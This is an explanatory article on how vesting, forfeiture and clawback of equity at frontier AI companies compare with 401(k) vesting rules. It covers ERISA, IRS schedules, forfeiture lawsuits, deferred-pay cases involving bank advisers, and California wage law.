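# Vesting, forfeiture and clawback of pay at frontier AI developers, compared with 401(k) rules

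## What vesting, forfeiture and clawback mean

Promised pay vests when it becomes the employee's own and no longer depends on their staying with the employer. An employee who leaves before then usually loses the pay, which is called forfeiture. In a clawback, the employer recovers or cancels pay that has already vested or been paid out. These terms matter a good deal at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because much of their employees' pay is equity that vests over several years. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) puts the company's workforce at about 4,000.

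Many American workers know vesting from a 401(k), a retirement account that an employer sets up and the worker pays into from salary. The employer often adds a matching contribution in proportion to what the worker saves, and the worker may have to stay for some years before owning that money.

Suppose an engineer at a private AI company has both a 401(k) match and an equity grant, and resigns after exactly two years. The grant was worth $1.2 million and vests over four years, a quarter each year. The figures in this example are invented and ignore investment gains and changes in the share price.

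| | Amount | She keeps | She loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own 401(k) savings | $40,000 | $40,000 | $0 |
| The employer's match | $20,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 |
| The equity grant | $1,200,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |

Her own savings were never at risk, since a worker's contributions always belong to the worker. The employer's match follows a schedule set out by the IRS, the federal tax agency. She owns 20% of the match after two years of service and all of it after six. Under the other common schedule, where nothing vests until the third year, she would have lost the whole $20,000.

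The two promises work in much the same way up to this point, but they differ in how they protect the money she keeps. The IRS explains that the employer cannot take back her $4,000 of vested match "for any reason". That rule comes from ERISA, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974, which protects private pension and benefit plans and generally does not cover equity grants. Her rights to the $600,000 of vested equity depend on her contract, which might let the company buy the equity back, stop her from selling it, or cancel it if she breaks some condition.

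### Cliffs and steps

Under cliff vesting, the employee owns nothing until a set date, and then owns a whole block. Under graded vesting, the share the employee owns rises in steps the longer they work there.

Start-up equity usually mixes the two. The standard grant runs for four years with a one-year cliff, according to Walker's *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, written for the equity-software company Carta. A new hire gets nothing for the first twelve months, then 25% at once, then the rest gradually. The engineer would keep none of her grant if the company let her go in month eleven, and at least $300,000 if it let her go in month thirteen.

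AI companies have started to drop the cliff. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI cut its cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was ending it, and that Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change over the summer. OpenAI's stated aim, as Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported it, was to encourage new staff to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first equity arrived. (The headline about ending the "vesting period" goes a bit far. The change concerned the wait for the first slice of a grant, and a new hire does not get the whole grant on day one.)

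### Losing what was never earned, and losing what was

The $600,000 that the engineer forfeits when she resigns was to be her pay for years three and four, which she did not work. If she criticises the company in an interview a year later and it cancels the $600,000 that had vested, that cancellation is a clawback of pay for the two years she did work.

People in the field treat the loss of vested pay as much more serious than the loss of unvested pay. In 2024, when OpenAI's exit papers for departing staff became public, Business Insider reported that a California employment lawyer, Chambord Benton-Hayes, called threats to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop."

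An employee who loses all her equity in month eleven has done eleven months of work, and it is odd to tell her that she never earned it. The Department of Labor's *FAQs about Retirement Plans and ERISA* describe vesting as the time in which workers "earn the right" to benefits, and "earn" in that sense means meeting the condition, however much work came before. A harsh schedule can therefore leave an employee with no equity after a lot of work, even without a clawback. The distinction between forfeiture and clawback still helps, because the employee could see the schedule when she signed and plan around the date, whereas a clawback upsets plans she made believing the money was hers.

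Whether a loss of pay counts as forfeiture depends on whether the pay had vested when the employee lost it, not on the label in the contract. A plan may use the word "forfeiture" for a term that cancels vested shares.

### The forms of pay

The 401(k) match is the simplest of these. It is money in an account whose balance workers can look up, and the only uncertainty when they leave is what percentage has vested.

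With a cash bonus that has a repayment term, the employer pays first, often on signing, and the employee agrees to return some or all of the money if they leave within a set period, such as a year. A vesting schedule imposes the same sort of condition, but recovering the bonus is a clawback because it has already been paid. The employee may have trouble repaying it if they have spent the money.

A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price. If the share is worth $50 and the option price is $10, the option is worth $40 to its holder, who must pay $10 to get the share. Many plans give departing employees only a short time to buy, often about three months, so an employee who lacks the cash can lose a vested option.

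A restricted stock unit (RSU) is a promise to deliver a share, or its cash value, once stated conditions are met. The holder does not have to buy anything. The usual condition is working at the company for a set period, but private companies often add a second, such as a stock-market listing or a sale of the company. An employee can complete a four-year service requirement and still have no vested RSUs if the second condition has not been met.

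Profit participation units (PPUs), OpenAI's own variant, gave staff a share of the company's future profits instead of a share of the company. Raines, in *OpenAI isn't selling equity*, explained that PPUs vested evenly over four years, that staff did not have to buy them, and that OpenAI valued them in job offers at the latest price investors had paid staff for them. They were worth nothing if the company never made a profit and the holder never found a buyer. OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, and its *Our structure* now describes all equity holders as owning the same type of traditional stock. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that the old cap on returns has also gone. PPUs still matter because the 2024 exit papers date from the years when staff held them.

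### Why vested equity can be hard to sell

The holder of a vested share in a listed company can usually sell it the same day. A private company's shares have no public market, and the company normally controls who may buy them. OpenAI (2025) warned in a public notice that nobody can transfer its equity, directly or indirectly, without its written consent, and that any attempt to do so is void. The ban covers pledging shares as collateral for a loan and signing contracts to hand over the shares, or their value, later. According to the notice, breaking the rule may also invalidate the underlying equity, so an employee could lose vested equity by trying to sell it without consent.

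Instead of a market, staff have tender offers, organised sales in which they may sell some of their equity to approved buyers. *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up*, by Victor and Woo, describes an early one in which investors bought profit units from employees. Tender offers have since become very large. In October 2025, more than 600 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion of equity, about $11 million each on average, according to HODL FM's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI capped each seller at $30 million, and more than 75 people hit the cap.

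The company decides when a tender offer happens and who may take part, which gives it further leverage over former employees. Fortune (2024) reported that earlier OpenAI offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. OpenAI told staff in June 2024 that it had changed the policy to let both groups participate equally. Someone excluded from a sale still owns the equity, so exclusion is neither forfeiture nor clawback. But the equity may be worth little to them if the next chance to sell is years away or never comes.

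A listing changes this gradually. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public, confirms that its stock had no public market before the offering. The shares began trading on November 18, 2026. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), staff, former staff and some other insiders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. Agreements not to sell, known as lock-ups, cover about 15.5 billion shares and expire in stages over about a year. That total includes investors' shares as well as employees', and shares that the company has yet to issue.

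A lock-up is separate from vesting. The holder of a locked share may own it outright but have to wait to sell it, and the price can fall in the meantime. Anthropic's stock opened at $111.50 and closed two days later at $88.30, about 21% lower. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*, put the combined holdings of roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion. That averages nearly $44 million each, but the average is a poor guide to a typical employee's holdings when some hold far more than others.

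OpenAI is still private. Altman said in September 2026 that the company would not go public until 2027 (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). EconoTimes later reported a date in the first half of that year (*OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Until then, staff who want to sell their shares depend on tender offers or on the company's consent to a private sale.

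### Why employers defer pay, and what workers object to

The reason employers give most often is retention. In the law firm Cooley's model text for companies about to go public, the company calls equity awards "an important retention tool" and a link between executives and long-term performance. If the engineer leaves after two years, she gives up $600,000, so a rival has to offer her that much more unless she wants to leave enough to accept the loss.

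Deferral also saves employers money. Aas (2024), in *Choosing Vesting Requirements for Qualified Retirement Plan Purposes*, points out that employers can reuse the 401(k) contributions that departing workers forfeit. When workers forfeit equity, the company never has to issue the shares, or can grant them to someone else.

Vesting can also affect who takes the job. A candidate who expects to leave after a year should value a four-year grant at about a quarter of its stated value, while one who plans to stay can count all of it. The offer therefore appeals more to candidates who plan to stay, even if the employer can't tell who they are. This sorting could happen even if vesting never persuaded any existing employee to stay, so a study that measures only whether staff stay longer might miss it.

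Some employers also want to use pay to influence employees' conduct. A bad-boy clause takes away benefits for named acts, such as theft or joining a competitor. The clause has an obvious justification, because without it an engineer who copied the company's code on her last day would leave with the same pay as everybody else. It is harder to settle which other acts the clause should name and who decides whether an employee committed one.

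Workers have several complaints about these terms. Fidelity's *What is vesting?* warns job seekers that a long schedule can make an offer less generous than it first looks. The schedule also binds only the employee, who must stay until the vesting date to collect, while the employer can usually dismiss them before then. An employee whose wealth is all in one company's unsellable stock also carries a risk that few financial advisers would recommend.

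The retention argument has weak support in research on 401(k) plans. The investment company Vanguard (2025) found no effect of vesting schedules on retention. It also found that workers forfeited money in 30% of job separations, losing an average of 40% of their final account balance, and that lower-income workers were affected most often. *Do Vesting Schedules Enhance Retention?* (2025), from the pension professionals' society ASPPA, interprets the research as showing that the schedules do "little to nothing" to keep people. These findings may not carry over to AI companies, because someone willing to lose $16,000 by leaving a job may be much less willing to lose $600,000.

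Employers can answer that the worker agreed to the terms, and that the sums are so large partly because workers can lose them. This seems a decent answer for a researcher who had three offers and a lawyer, but it is much weaker when the worker first sees the term when leaving.

At a frontier developer, these terms also matter to people outside the company. Some of the staff who hold this equity test models for dangerous behaviour or design safeguards, and they may know of a problem before any regulator does. The threat of forfeiture might keep them in their jobs, and it might also keep them quiet. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question of whether staff would stay on the day Anthropic listed. As vested shares there become easier to sell, the financial reason to stay depends increasingly on unvested equity.

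Unvested pay can also make current employees careful about what they say, if they think speaking up could get them dismissed. It no longer has this effect after they resign, because they forfeit it when they leave. To use money to keep a former employee quiet, a company has to threaten something the person still holds, usually their vested equity or their chance to sell it.

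## What an employer may take back under a 401(k) plan

A 401(k) plan gives an employer very little leverage over former employees. The employer can recover matching contributions that have not vested, but Congress has capped how long vesting may take. Section 411(a) of the Internal Revenue Code's *Minimum vesting standards* makes the cap a condition of the plan's tax advantages. A parallel section of ERISA, also titled *Minimum vesting standards*, imposes the cap on pension plans directly.

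What an employee could lose depends first on who contributed the money, then on the kind of match, the vesting schedule, and whether some event has overridden the schedule.

### Whose money it is, and what kind of match

A worker always keeps her own contributions and the earnings on them, whether she contributed before or after tax, as Berger explains in *Vesting in Company Plans and New IRS Forfeiture Rules*. Earnings on the employer's match vest on the same schedule as the match.

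An ordinary 401(k) plan must pass a test comparing how much highly paid staff save with how much everyone else saves. An employer can skip the test by running a "safe harbor" plan, in which it promises a set contribution. According to the IRS's *Issue Snapshot* on matching contributions, the match that earns this exemption must vest at once in a traditional safe harbor plan, but may take up to two years of service to vest in a qualified automatic contribution arrangement, which enrols workers unless they opt out. Matches in a SIMPLE 401(k), a simplified plan for small employers, also vest at once.

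In a traditional safe harbor plan, the basic match is all of the first 3% of pay that an employee saves and half of the next 2%. For an employee earning $200,000, that is $8,000 a year, and she owns it immediately. Under the automatic arrangement, the basic match is all of the first 1% and half of the next 5%, or $7,000 a year for the same employee, and she could lose all of it if she leaves before completing two years of service.

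A safe harbor plan can still include employer contributions that a worker forfeits by leaving before they vest. An employer can qualify for the safe harbor exemption by contributing a flat 3% of pay for everyone, then add a match that vests on any lawful schedule. In one IRS example, a safe harbor plan matches half of what workers save, up to 6% of pay, and the match vests only after three years. A worker therefore needs the vesting schedule for each type of employer contribution, which the plan's summary document should give.

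### The slowest schedules the law allows

Any other match must vest at least as fast as a three-year cliff or a six-year graded schedule, under which 20% vests after the second year of service and another 20% after each later year.

Take an employee who earns $200,000 and saves at least 6% of it, which is $12,000 a year. Her employer adds half of that, $6,000 a year. Ignoring investment returns, this is what she would lose by leaving after each full year of service:

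| Years of service | Total match | Vested under cliff | Lost under cliff | Vested under graded | Lost under graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000 | 0% | $6,000 | 0% | $6,000 |
| 2 | $12,000 | 0% | $12,000 | 20% | $9,600 |
| 3 | $18,000 | 100% | $0 | 40% | $10,800 |
| 4 | $24,000 | 100% | $0 | 60% | $9,600 |
| 5 | $30,000 | 100% | $0 | 80% | $6,000 |
| 6 | $36,000 | 100% | $0 | 100% | $0 |

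An employee who leaves after two years with $12,000 in employer contributions loses all of it under a three-year cliff schedule, $9,600 under a six-year graded schedule, and nothing under immediate vesting.

The graded schedule is better for her only if she leaves with at least two years of service but fewer than three. With at least three years but fewer than six, she would keep more under the cliff schedule. Her loss under the graded schedule grows between the second and third years, because the total match rises by half while the unvested share falls only from 80% to 60%.

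The worst time to leave is just before the cliff, when she could lose nearly $18,000, or about 9% of a year's salary.

An employer can make its vesting schedule less generous, but it cannot lower the percentage that a worker already owns of the money in her account. It must also let anyone with at least three years of service choose to stay on the old schedule.

### How a plan counts a year of service

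The Internal Revenue Code defines a year of service as a 12-month period, set by the plan, in which the employee works at least 1,000 hours. Someone working 40 hours a week reaches 1,000 hours in 25 weeks.

In an IRS example, John started work in June 2007 and quit in August 2011, a little over four years later. His plan counted each calendar year in which he worked 1,000 hours, so he had five years of service, from 2007 to 2011, and owned 80% of his account. Some plans instead measure the total time employed, which National Underwriter's *What vesting standards must a qualified plan meet?* calls elapsed time. By that count, John would have had four years of service and owned 60%.

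The difference can matter even more under a cliff. Under John's method, a full-time employee who started in early June 2024 would pass 1,000 hours for the third calendar year in late June 2026. She would then own her whole match under a "three-year" cliff after about 25 months of work. An employee who is thinking of resigning may want to ask the plan's administrator for the exact vesting date first.

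When counting years of service, a plan may also ignore work before the age of 18 and years before the employer had a 401(k) plan or a predecessor to it. The second exclusion could affect the early staff of a start-up that took a few years to set up a plan.

### Events that vest the whole match

Some events, such as reaching normal retirement age, give workers full ownership of their match however short their service. The plan can set that age, but no later than 65 or the fifth anniversary of joining the plan, whichever comes later. If the plan uses 65, an employee who joins at 64 owns her whole match at 65.

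Ending the plan has the same effect for everyone in it. An employer therefore can't shut down its 401(k) and keep the unvested matches.

Layoffs can also vest the employer match if they are large enough to cause a partial termination of the plan, because the affected workers must then own everything in their accounts. Whether layoffs are large enough depends on the facts, but under a 2007 ruling the IRS presumes a partial termination once the employer has cut at least 20% of the plan's participants. Congress used a similar threshold in its pandemic relief. According to National Underwriter, a plan was not treated as partially terminated if it had at least 80% as many active participants in March 2021 as in March 2020.

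An employee who loses her job in a large layoff may therefore be owed money she would have forfeited by resigning a few months earlier. A forfeiture on her final statement is worth checking, since the employer may not have counted the layoffs as a partial termination.

The statute lets a plan withhold the employer's contributions when a worker dies, except where a surviving spouse is entitled to an annuity. Many plans, however, vest the whole match on death or disability, according to Berger.

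### When the worker actually loses the money

According to the IRS, a worker may forfeit the unvested part of her account when the plan pays the account out, or when she has worked no more than 500 hours a year for five years, so leaving the job does not by itself complete a forfeiture.

The employee on $200,000 who leaves after two years under the graded schedule has an account holding at least $24,000 of her own savings and $12,000 of match, of which she owns $2,400. If she withdraws her money or moves it to a new employer's plan, the old plan can forfeit the other $9,600. If she leaves the account where it is, the plan may have to wait to forfeit that amount, and she could return to the employer and continue vesting. The plan cannot force a payout, because it needs her consent when her vested balance is above $7,000.

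A worker who cashed out a partly vested account and later returned to the company can generally repay the withdrawal and have the plan count her earlier service again. She normally has five years from her return to repay it, but she loses that option if her absence included five straight years with 500 or fewer hours of service in each.

The plan must credit parents with up to 501 hours for an absence due to pregnancy, birth, adoption or care of a newborn, which is just enough to keep a year of leave from counting as a break in service.

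The rule that an employer can't take back vested money also has a narrow exception. If a worker saves more than the legal limits allow, the employer can take back the match on the excess. This corrects a contribution error and doesn't depend on when or why she left.

### Where the forfeited money goes

The unvested match that a worker forfeits goes into a separate account within the plan rather than being paid to the employer. Under a rule that the Treasury proposed on February 24, 2023, the plan could spend the money on administrative costs, put it towards the employer's future contributions, or share it among the remaining workers. It would have to do so within 12 months after the end of the plan year of the forfeiture. A calendar-year plan, for example, would have until the end of 2027 to use a forfeiture from March 2026. Anyone drafting a plan would need to check whether the Treasury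 has made the rule final.

Berger illustrates the deadline with a company whose December layoff produces $200,000 in forfeitures. (If that layoff were big enough to be a partial termination, the workers who lost their jobs would own their matches and there would be no such pot of money to spend.)

Employers have faced a wave of lawsuits for using forfeitures to cover their own contributions. If the employer owes the remaining staff $100,000 in matches, and the plan holds the $9,600 that the departing employee forfeited, the employer can use that money and pay in only $90,400. The $9,600 stays in the plan, but the employer saves that amount. If the plan had instead spent it on administrative costs that workers would otherwise pay, the workers would have saved the money.

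The plaintiffs call this self-dealing. ERISA requires a plan's fiduciaries, the people who run it, to act in the interests of its members. Bloomberg Law's *Rising Tide of 401(k) Forfeiture Suits Reaches Appellate Level* describes the claim that companies break this duty when they use forfeitures to fund contributions they already owe. Employers reply that the practice is old and that the rules permit it. Law360's *Biz, Benefits Groups Tell 4th Circ. To Nix 401(k) Forfeiture Suit* reported that business groups told an appeals court it would be "exceedingly odd" to let a case against Northrop Grumman proceed when federal regulations allow the practice. The remaining workers also still receive the full match the plan promised them, which makes it harder to say what they have lost.

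Early rulings conflicted. In 2024 a federal judge in San Diego let a suit against Qualcomm go ahead, and a month later another California judge dismissed a similar one against HP, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Employer Forfeited Funds Complaint Against HP Inc. 401(k) Plan Is Dismissed*. The HP plaintiff, Paul Hutchins, amended his complaint, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed that version too in its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff's First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2025). He appealed, and in July 2025 the Department of Labor, which enforces much of ERISA, filed a brief supporting HP.

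Employers have won most of the rulings since. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) counted 32 district court opinions by February 2026, and in the vast majority the judge found that the workers had not stated a viable claim. Mondaq's *January 2026 Forfeiture Litigation Update* (2026) counted at least six cases with surviving claims, but noted that courts have mostly rejected the broad argument that forfeitures must always go to workers or their expenses, whatever the plan's terms.

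Plaintiffs have still filed nearly 100 of these suits in three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Seeks Time During HP 401(k) Forfeiture Argument* (2026). Another law firm, Mayer Brown (2026), knew of seven settlements by January 2026, and the four with announced amounts ranged from $1.15 million to $9.6 million. Most came early, some before a judge had ruled on a motion to dismiss, so they are weak evidence that the claims have merit.

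The first appeals court to rule did not decide whether the practice is lawful. On May 12, 2026, the Eighth Circuit held that Thomas Matula, a former Wells Fargo employee, could not sue because he had not alleged any harm to his own account. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fargo 401(k) Forfeiture Case Tossed by Appeals Court* (2026) reports that his lawyer conceded this at the hearing. But the court also sent the case back because the trial judge had been wrong to dismiss it permanently, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Issues 1st Appellate ERISA Forfeiture Decision, Orders Remand* (2026).

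Two more appeals courts heard arguments later that month. The Ninth Circuit judges in the HP case gave few clues about their views. In the Third Circuit, two of three judges seemed willing to revive suits against Honeywell and Siemens, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Judges Appear Split Over Siemens, Honeywell 401(k) Forfeitures* (2026). One of those two, Peter Phipps, wondered why a plan would give its managers a choice over forfeitures if the company had always meant to use the money for its own benefit. No decision from either court had surfaced by early October 2026.

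Employers can address Phipps's question by specifying in the plan document how forfeitures must be used. The managers then have no choice to make, and a plaintiff has less to attack. The dispute is over who benefits from the $9,600 the departed employee forfeited, and she does not get it back whichever side wins.

### What a bad-boy clause can reach

A 401(k) plan may contain a bad-boy clause, but the employer can use it to take back only the part of a match that vested sooner than the law required. Several appeals courts have ruled this way, including the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, in *Hummell v. S.E. Rykoff & Co.* (1980). According to National Underwriter, the courts find the statutory vesting schedule closest to the plan's own and work out how much the worker would have owned under it when the forfeiture occurred. The employer cannot take back that amount.

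Suppose the employee with the $6,000 match is in a plan that vests the match immediately but cancels it for anyone who joins a competitor. She leaves for a competitor after two years, with $12,000 in matching contributions. If the closest statutory schedule is the three-year cliff, the plan can take all of it, because that schedule guarantees nothing before three years. If it is the graded schedule, she keeps $2,400. After three years the cliff would protect the whole match, and after six years either schedule would.

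The reasoning is that the employer could lawfully have made her wait three years for any of the money. Offering her immediate ownership on the condition that she does not join a rival leaves her no worse off than the legal minimum, and better off if she keeps to the condition. But a worker who reads "100% vested" in a benefits summary will probably not guess that the plan can cancel the money. Some courts have addressed this by distinguishing "vested" from "nonforfeitable", which is legally accurate but unlikely to help anyone reading the summary.

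An employer already using one of the slowest vesting schedules allowed gains nothing from such a clause, because no money vests sooner than the law requires. The clause probably can't apply to a traditional safe harbor match either, because the plan keeps its exemption only if the worker owns that match at all times.

This limit applies however serious the misconduct is. If an employee steals from her employer after three years under the cliff, the company can sue her for what she took or report her to the police, but it can't cancel her match as a punishment.

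### Firing someone before the vesting date

Section 510 of ERISA forbids an employer from firing a worker to keep the 401(k) match from vesting. If an employer does this repeatedly, the plan may also have to adopt a faster vesting schedule, according to National Underwriter.

The best-known case is *Ingersoll-Rand Co. v. McClendon*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1990. Perry McClendon sold construction equipment for Ingersoll-Rand, whose pension vested after ten years. The company fired him after nine years and eight months, citing a company-wide reduction in staff. McClendon sued in Texas under state law, claiming that the real reason was to avoid paying into his pension. The Court held that ERISA displaced his state claim because section 510 already covered such firings. Workers with a complaint like McClendon's must therefore use the federal remedy, even if state law would offer more.

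McClendon had already earned his pension when the company fired him, though he did not know it when he sued. The federal rules for counting service gave him enough credit to meet the ten-year requirement.

Section 510 is hard to use because the employee has to prove what the employer intended. Showing that the dismissal cost her the match is not enough, and an employer can usually point to a layoff or a poor review. She can still bring a federal claim, however. An engineer whom an AI company dismisses in month eleven, a few weeks before the first $300,000 of her equity vests, has a claim under section 510 only if ERISA covers the grant.

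## Finding which law governs a grant of equity

ERISA probably doesn't cover an ordinary equity grant at an AI company. A lawyer would still check this first, because ERISA displaces most state law where it applies. If the grant falls outside ERISA, the lawyer looks next at the state law that governs the contract. Federal tax law comes last. It affects how companies write vesting conditions but doesn't limit what an employer may take back.

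### Whether the grant is a pension plan

ERISA's vesting rules apply to pension plans. An arrangement counts as a pension plan if it provides retirement income, or if it results in employees deferring income until they leave the job or later. The second test could cover a lot of ordinary pay. For example, a company that lets a retiring engineer's RSUs keep vesting pays her after she has left.

The Labor Department narrowed ERISA's definition of a pension plan in 1975. Its regulation excludes "bonuses for work performed", unless the employer systematically defers them until employees leave or pays them to provide retirement income. Most equity plans rely on this exclusion.

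Employers can also avoid the vesting rules with a "top hat" plan, an unfunded plan that mainly provides deferred compensation to a select group of managers or highly paid staff. ERISA covers top hat plans but exempts them from its rules on vesting, funding and fiduciary duty. Employees can sue under ERISA for what the plan promised them, but they may be worse off than with no ERISA coverage, because ERISA generally displaces their state-law claims without giving them a minimum vesting schedule.

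An AI company that grants equity to nearly everyone would struggle to describe its whole workforce as a select group, however well it pays them. It could more easily set up a separate top hat plan for its executives.

### The bank advisers' claims

In the main recent cases, financial advisers at two banks lost deferred pay when they left and argued that ERISA's vesting rules protected it. The Department of Labor's *Advisory Opinion 2025-03A* (2025) describes the arrangement at Morgan Stanley. The bank defers between 1.5% and 15.5% of an adviser's incentive pay. A quarter of the deferred amount is stock, which vests four years after the grant, and the rest is cash, which vests after six.

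Advisers who resign before those dates generally lose the awards. The bank can also cancel an award if the adviser disparages the firm or discloses confidential information before the payment date, or if the adviser joins a nearby competitor within a year of leaving.

Matthew Shafer left Morgan Stanley for Raymond James in 2018 and led a proposed class action, according to Financial Planning's *Aiming to get deferred comp ruling overturned, Morgan Stanley misses*. In November 2023 Judge Paul Gardephe, of the federal district court in Manhattan, found that ERISA governed Morgan Stanley's deferred compensation awards. He treated them as commissions rather than bonuses because their size depended partly on the revenue each adviser brought in, according to PLANADVISER's *DOL Opinion Fuels Clash Over Whether Morgan Stanley's Adviser Pay Is Really...* He also relied on ERISA's wording about deferring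 income. Don Mazursky, a benefits lawyer, told PLANADVISER that on this reading a single payment to a former employee would turn the whole programme into a pension plan.

Mazursky called that "a very extreme interpretation". He pointed out that ERISA would vest advisers fully after three years of service, overriding the bank's separate schedule for each award. An adviser with ten years' service would own each new award on the day the bank made it, so the award would give her no incentive to stay.

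Gardephe nevertheless sent the advisers to arbitration, so he never ordered the bank to pay them. A year later he refused to reconsider his ERISA finding, as Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley Loses Reconsideration Bid in Ex-Adviser Suit* (2024) reported. The bank then appealed, but the Second Circuit dismissed the appeal for lack of jurisdiction in *Shafer v. Morgan Stanley* (2025), leaving the finding in place without deciding whether it was right. The judges noted that Morgan Stanley could still argue to each arbitration panel that the finding was both wrong and unnecessary. The bank admitted that it had already won some arbitrations with this argument.

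Arbitrators have ruled inconsistently. In March 2024 a panel in Chicago ordered Morgan Stanley to pay former advisers about $3 million, according to InvestmentNews' *Finra orders Morgan Stanley to pay ex-brokers roughly $3M* (2024). Three months later another panel rejected eight advisers' claims for $855,000, although the bank had lost a $1.1 million case weeks earlier, according to InvestmentNews' *Morgan Stanley beats ex-Fla. advisors' claims to deferred compensation* (2024). Bloomberg Law's *Morgan Stanley, Merrill Lynch Pay Plans Land in Legal Spotlight* reports that hundreds of former advisers have filed claims. One panel's award doesn't bind the next, so advisers can't learn much about their own chances from a colleague's case.

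In September 2025 the Department of Labor sided with Morgan Stanley. It considered the awards bonuses, and payments to people who had left only incidental. Current employees had received 91.8% of the stock distributions and 85.3% of the cash over the years it examined. The bank had also told advisers every year that the programme was not a retirement plan. The Department relied on facts the bank had supplied, and did not say whether the terms on disparagement, competition and soliciting clients were reasonable.

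Such an opinion binds only the party that asked for it, but arbitrators may still give it weight. In October 2025, three former advisers with pending arbitrations sued the government over the Morgan Stanley opinion (*Sheresky v. US*). The government replied that the opinion was not a final agency action and that the advisers had shown no harm (Bloomberg Law, *DOL Seeks to Toss Suit Over Advisory Opinion on Morgan Stanley*, 2026). In April 2026, the advisers asked the judge to certify a class of 217 people (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Morgan Stanley Advisers Want Class in Suit Over ERISA Opinion*, 2026).

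That same month the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Merrill Lynch in a similar case. Kelly Milligan had worked there for 21 years and resigned in 2021 to co-found a competitor. He lost cash awards that took eight years to vest, far longer than a 401(k) plan could require. Judge Wynn (2026), in *Milligan v. Merrill Lynch, Pierce, Fenner & Smith*, held that the awards were bonuses and that ERISA did not protect them.

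Milligan had argued that the court should ignore the bonus regulation because it contradicted the statute. This was a serious argument because the Supreme Court had told judges in 2024 to stop deferring routinely to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Wynn answered that Congress had expressly authorised the Department to define trade terms in ERISA. The Department had also issued the rule within a year of the statute and had never changed the relevant part.

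Judge Wilkinson agreed in a separate opinion in *Milligan* and warned of the consequences of counting every payment made after someone leaves. Most workers receive their last paycheck after their last day, and nobody thinks that makes the payroll a pension plan. The example shows that one late payment isn't enough to make a plan a pension plan. It is less helpful for a plan that makes, say, 40% of its payments to former staff, and neither judge named a percentage at which the exclusion would stop applying. The court didn't need to, because about 92% of the advisers whom Merrill paid between 2018 and 2024 still worked there.

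Milligan's lawyer said they were considering asking the full Fourth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Financial Planning's *Merrill beats ex-advisor in deferred comp-retirement case*.

### Applying the bank cases to an AI company

Wynn listed six factors that can help a court decide whether a plan pays bonuses. Four of them favour an AI company that grants RSUs:

- The RSU is a promise, and the company sets no money aside to pay for it.
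- Employees normally can't choose to postpone delivery until they leave.
- Companies don't usually present equity as a source of retirement income.
- The award's value depends on how well the company does.

A fifth factor, whether the plan covers everyone or only selected people, would count against a company that grants equity to its whole staff. The last factor is whether the employee gave up money she would otherwise have received immediately, which could matter if a company let new hires swap salary for equity. In *Tolbert v. RBC Capital Markets* (2014), the Fifth Circuit found that ERISA covered a plan that required employees to defer some of their pay, let them defer more, and gave them the option of collecting it after they left.

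Employers have mostly won cases about equity itself. Wynn cited an Eighth Circuit ruling on phantom stock, which pays the value of shares without delivering any. Seven key people at a manufacturer held it and could cash it in at any time after a five-year vesting period. The court called the arrangement a "classic 'bonus' situation".

The Fourth Circuit's ruling doesn't bind a court in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, because the circuit hears appeals only from Maryland, Virginia, West Virginia and the Carolinas. But the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, had already reached a similar result in *Rich v. Shrader* (2016), a case about stock rights at the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The Sixth Circuit read the definition of a pension plan more broadly in *Wilson v. Safelite Group* (2019).

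Unlike the banks, a private AI company may end up making a large share of its RSU payments to people who have already left, if the RSUs vest only after a stock-market listing and the listing takes many years. A former employee could argue that the company was systematically deferring their income. The company would answer that payment depended on the listing, not on when anyone left. The company's argument seems stronger, but Mazursky warns in PLANADVISER that longer vesting and payment periods increase an employer's exposure. He described one company with a seven-year schedule that reclassified its plan as a top hat plan because turnover had made payments to former staff too likely.

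The engineer dismissed in month eleven, just before $300,000 of equity vests, therefore probably can't use section 510 of ERISA and has to rely on state law.

### What California lets an employer take back

California requires employers to pay all earned wages promptly when someone leaves, and no private agreement can override that. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the state's Supreme Court considered how this rule affects unvested stock. Schachter, a stockbroker, had chosen to take part of his pay as discounted company shares that vested after two years. He resigned before they vested and lost both the shares and the pay he had put into them.

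He argued that the company had kept his wages. The court disagreed because an employee earns incentive pay only by meeting its conditions, and his required him to stay for two years. He had also chosen the arrangement himself, and the plan returned the cash to anyone the company dismissed without cause. An AI employee who joins on the company's standard terms has less choice. Even so, the ruling makes it very hard to argue in California that forfeiting unvested equity on resignation is wage theft.

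The engineer in month eleven has a somewhat different complaint, because she didn't choose to leave. In *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000), the same court left room for a claim that an employer fired someone in bad faith to cheat them out of pay they had already earned. The company would reply, citing *Schachter*, that she had not earned the shares. Her claim might be stronger if she could prove that the company fired her because of the vesting date, but she would have no statute like section 510 to rely on.

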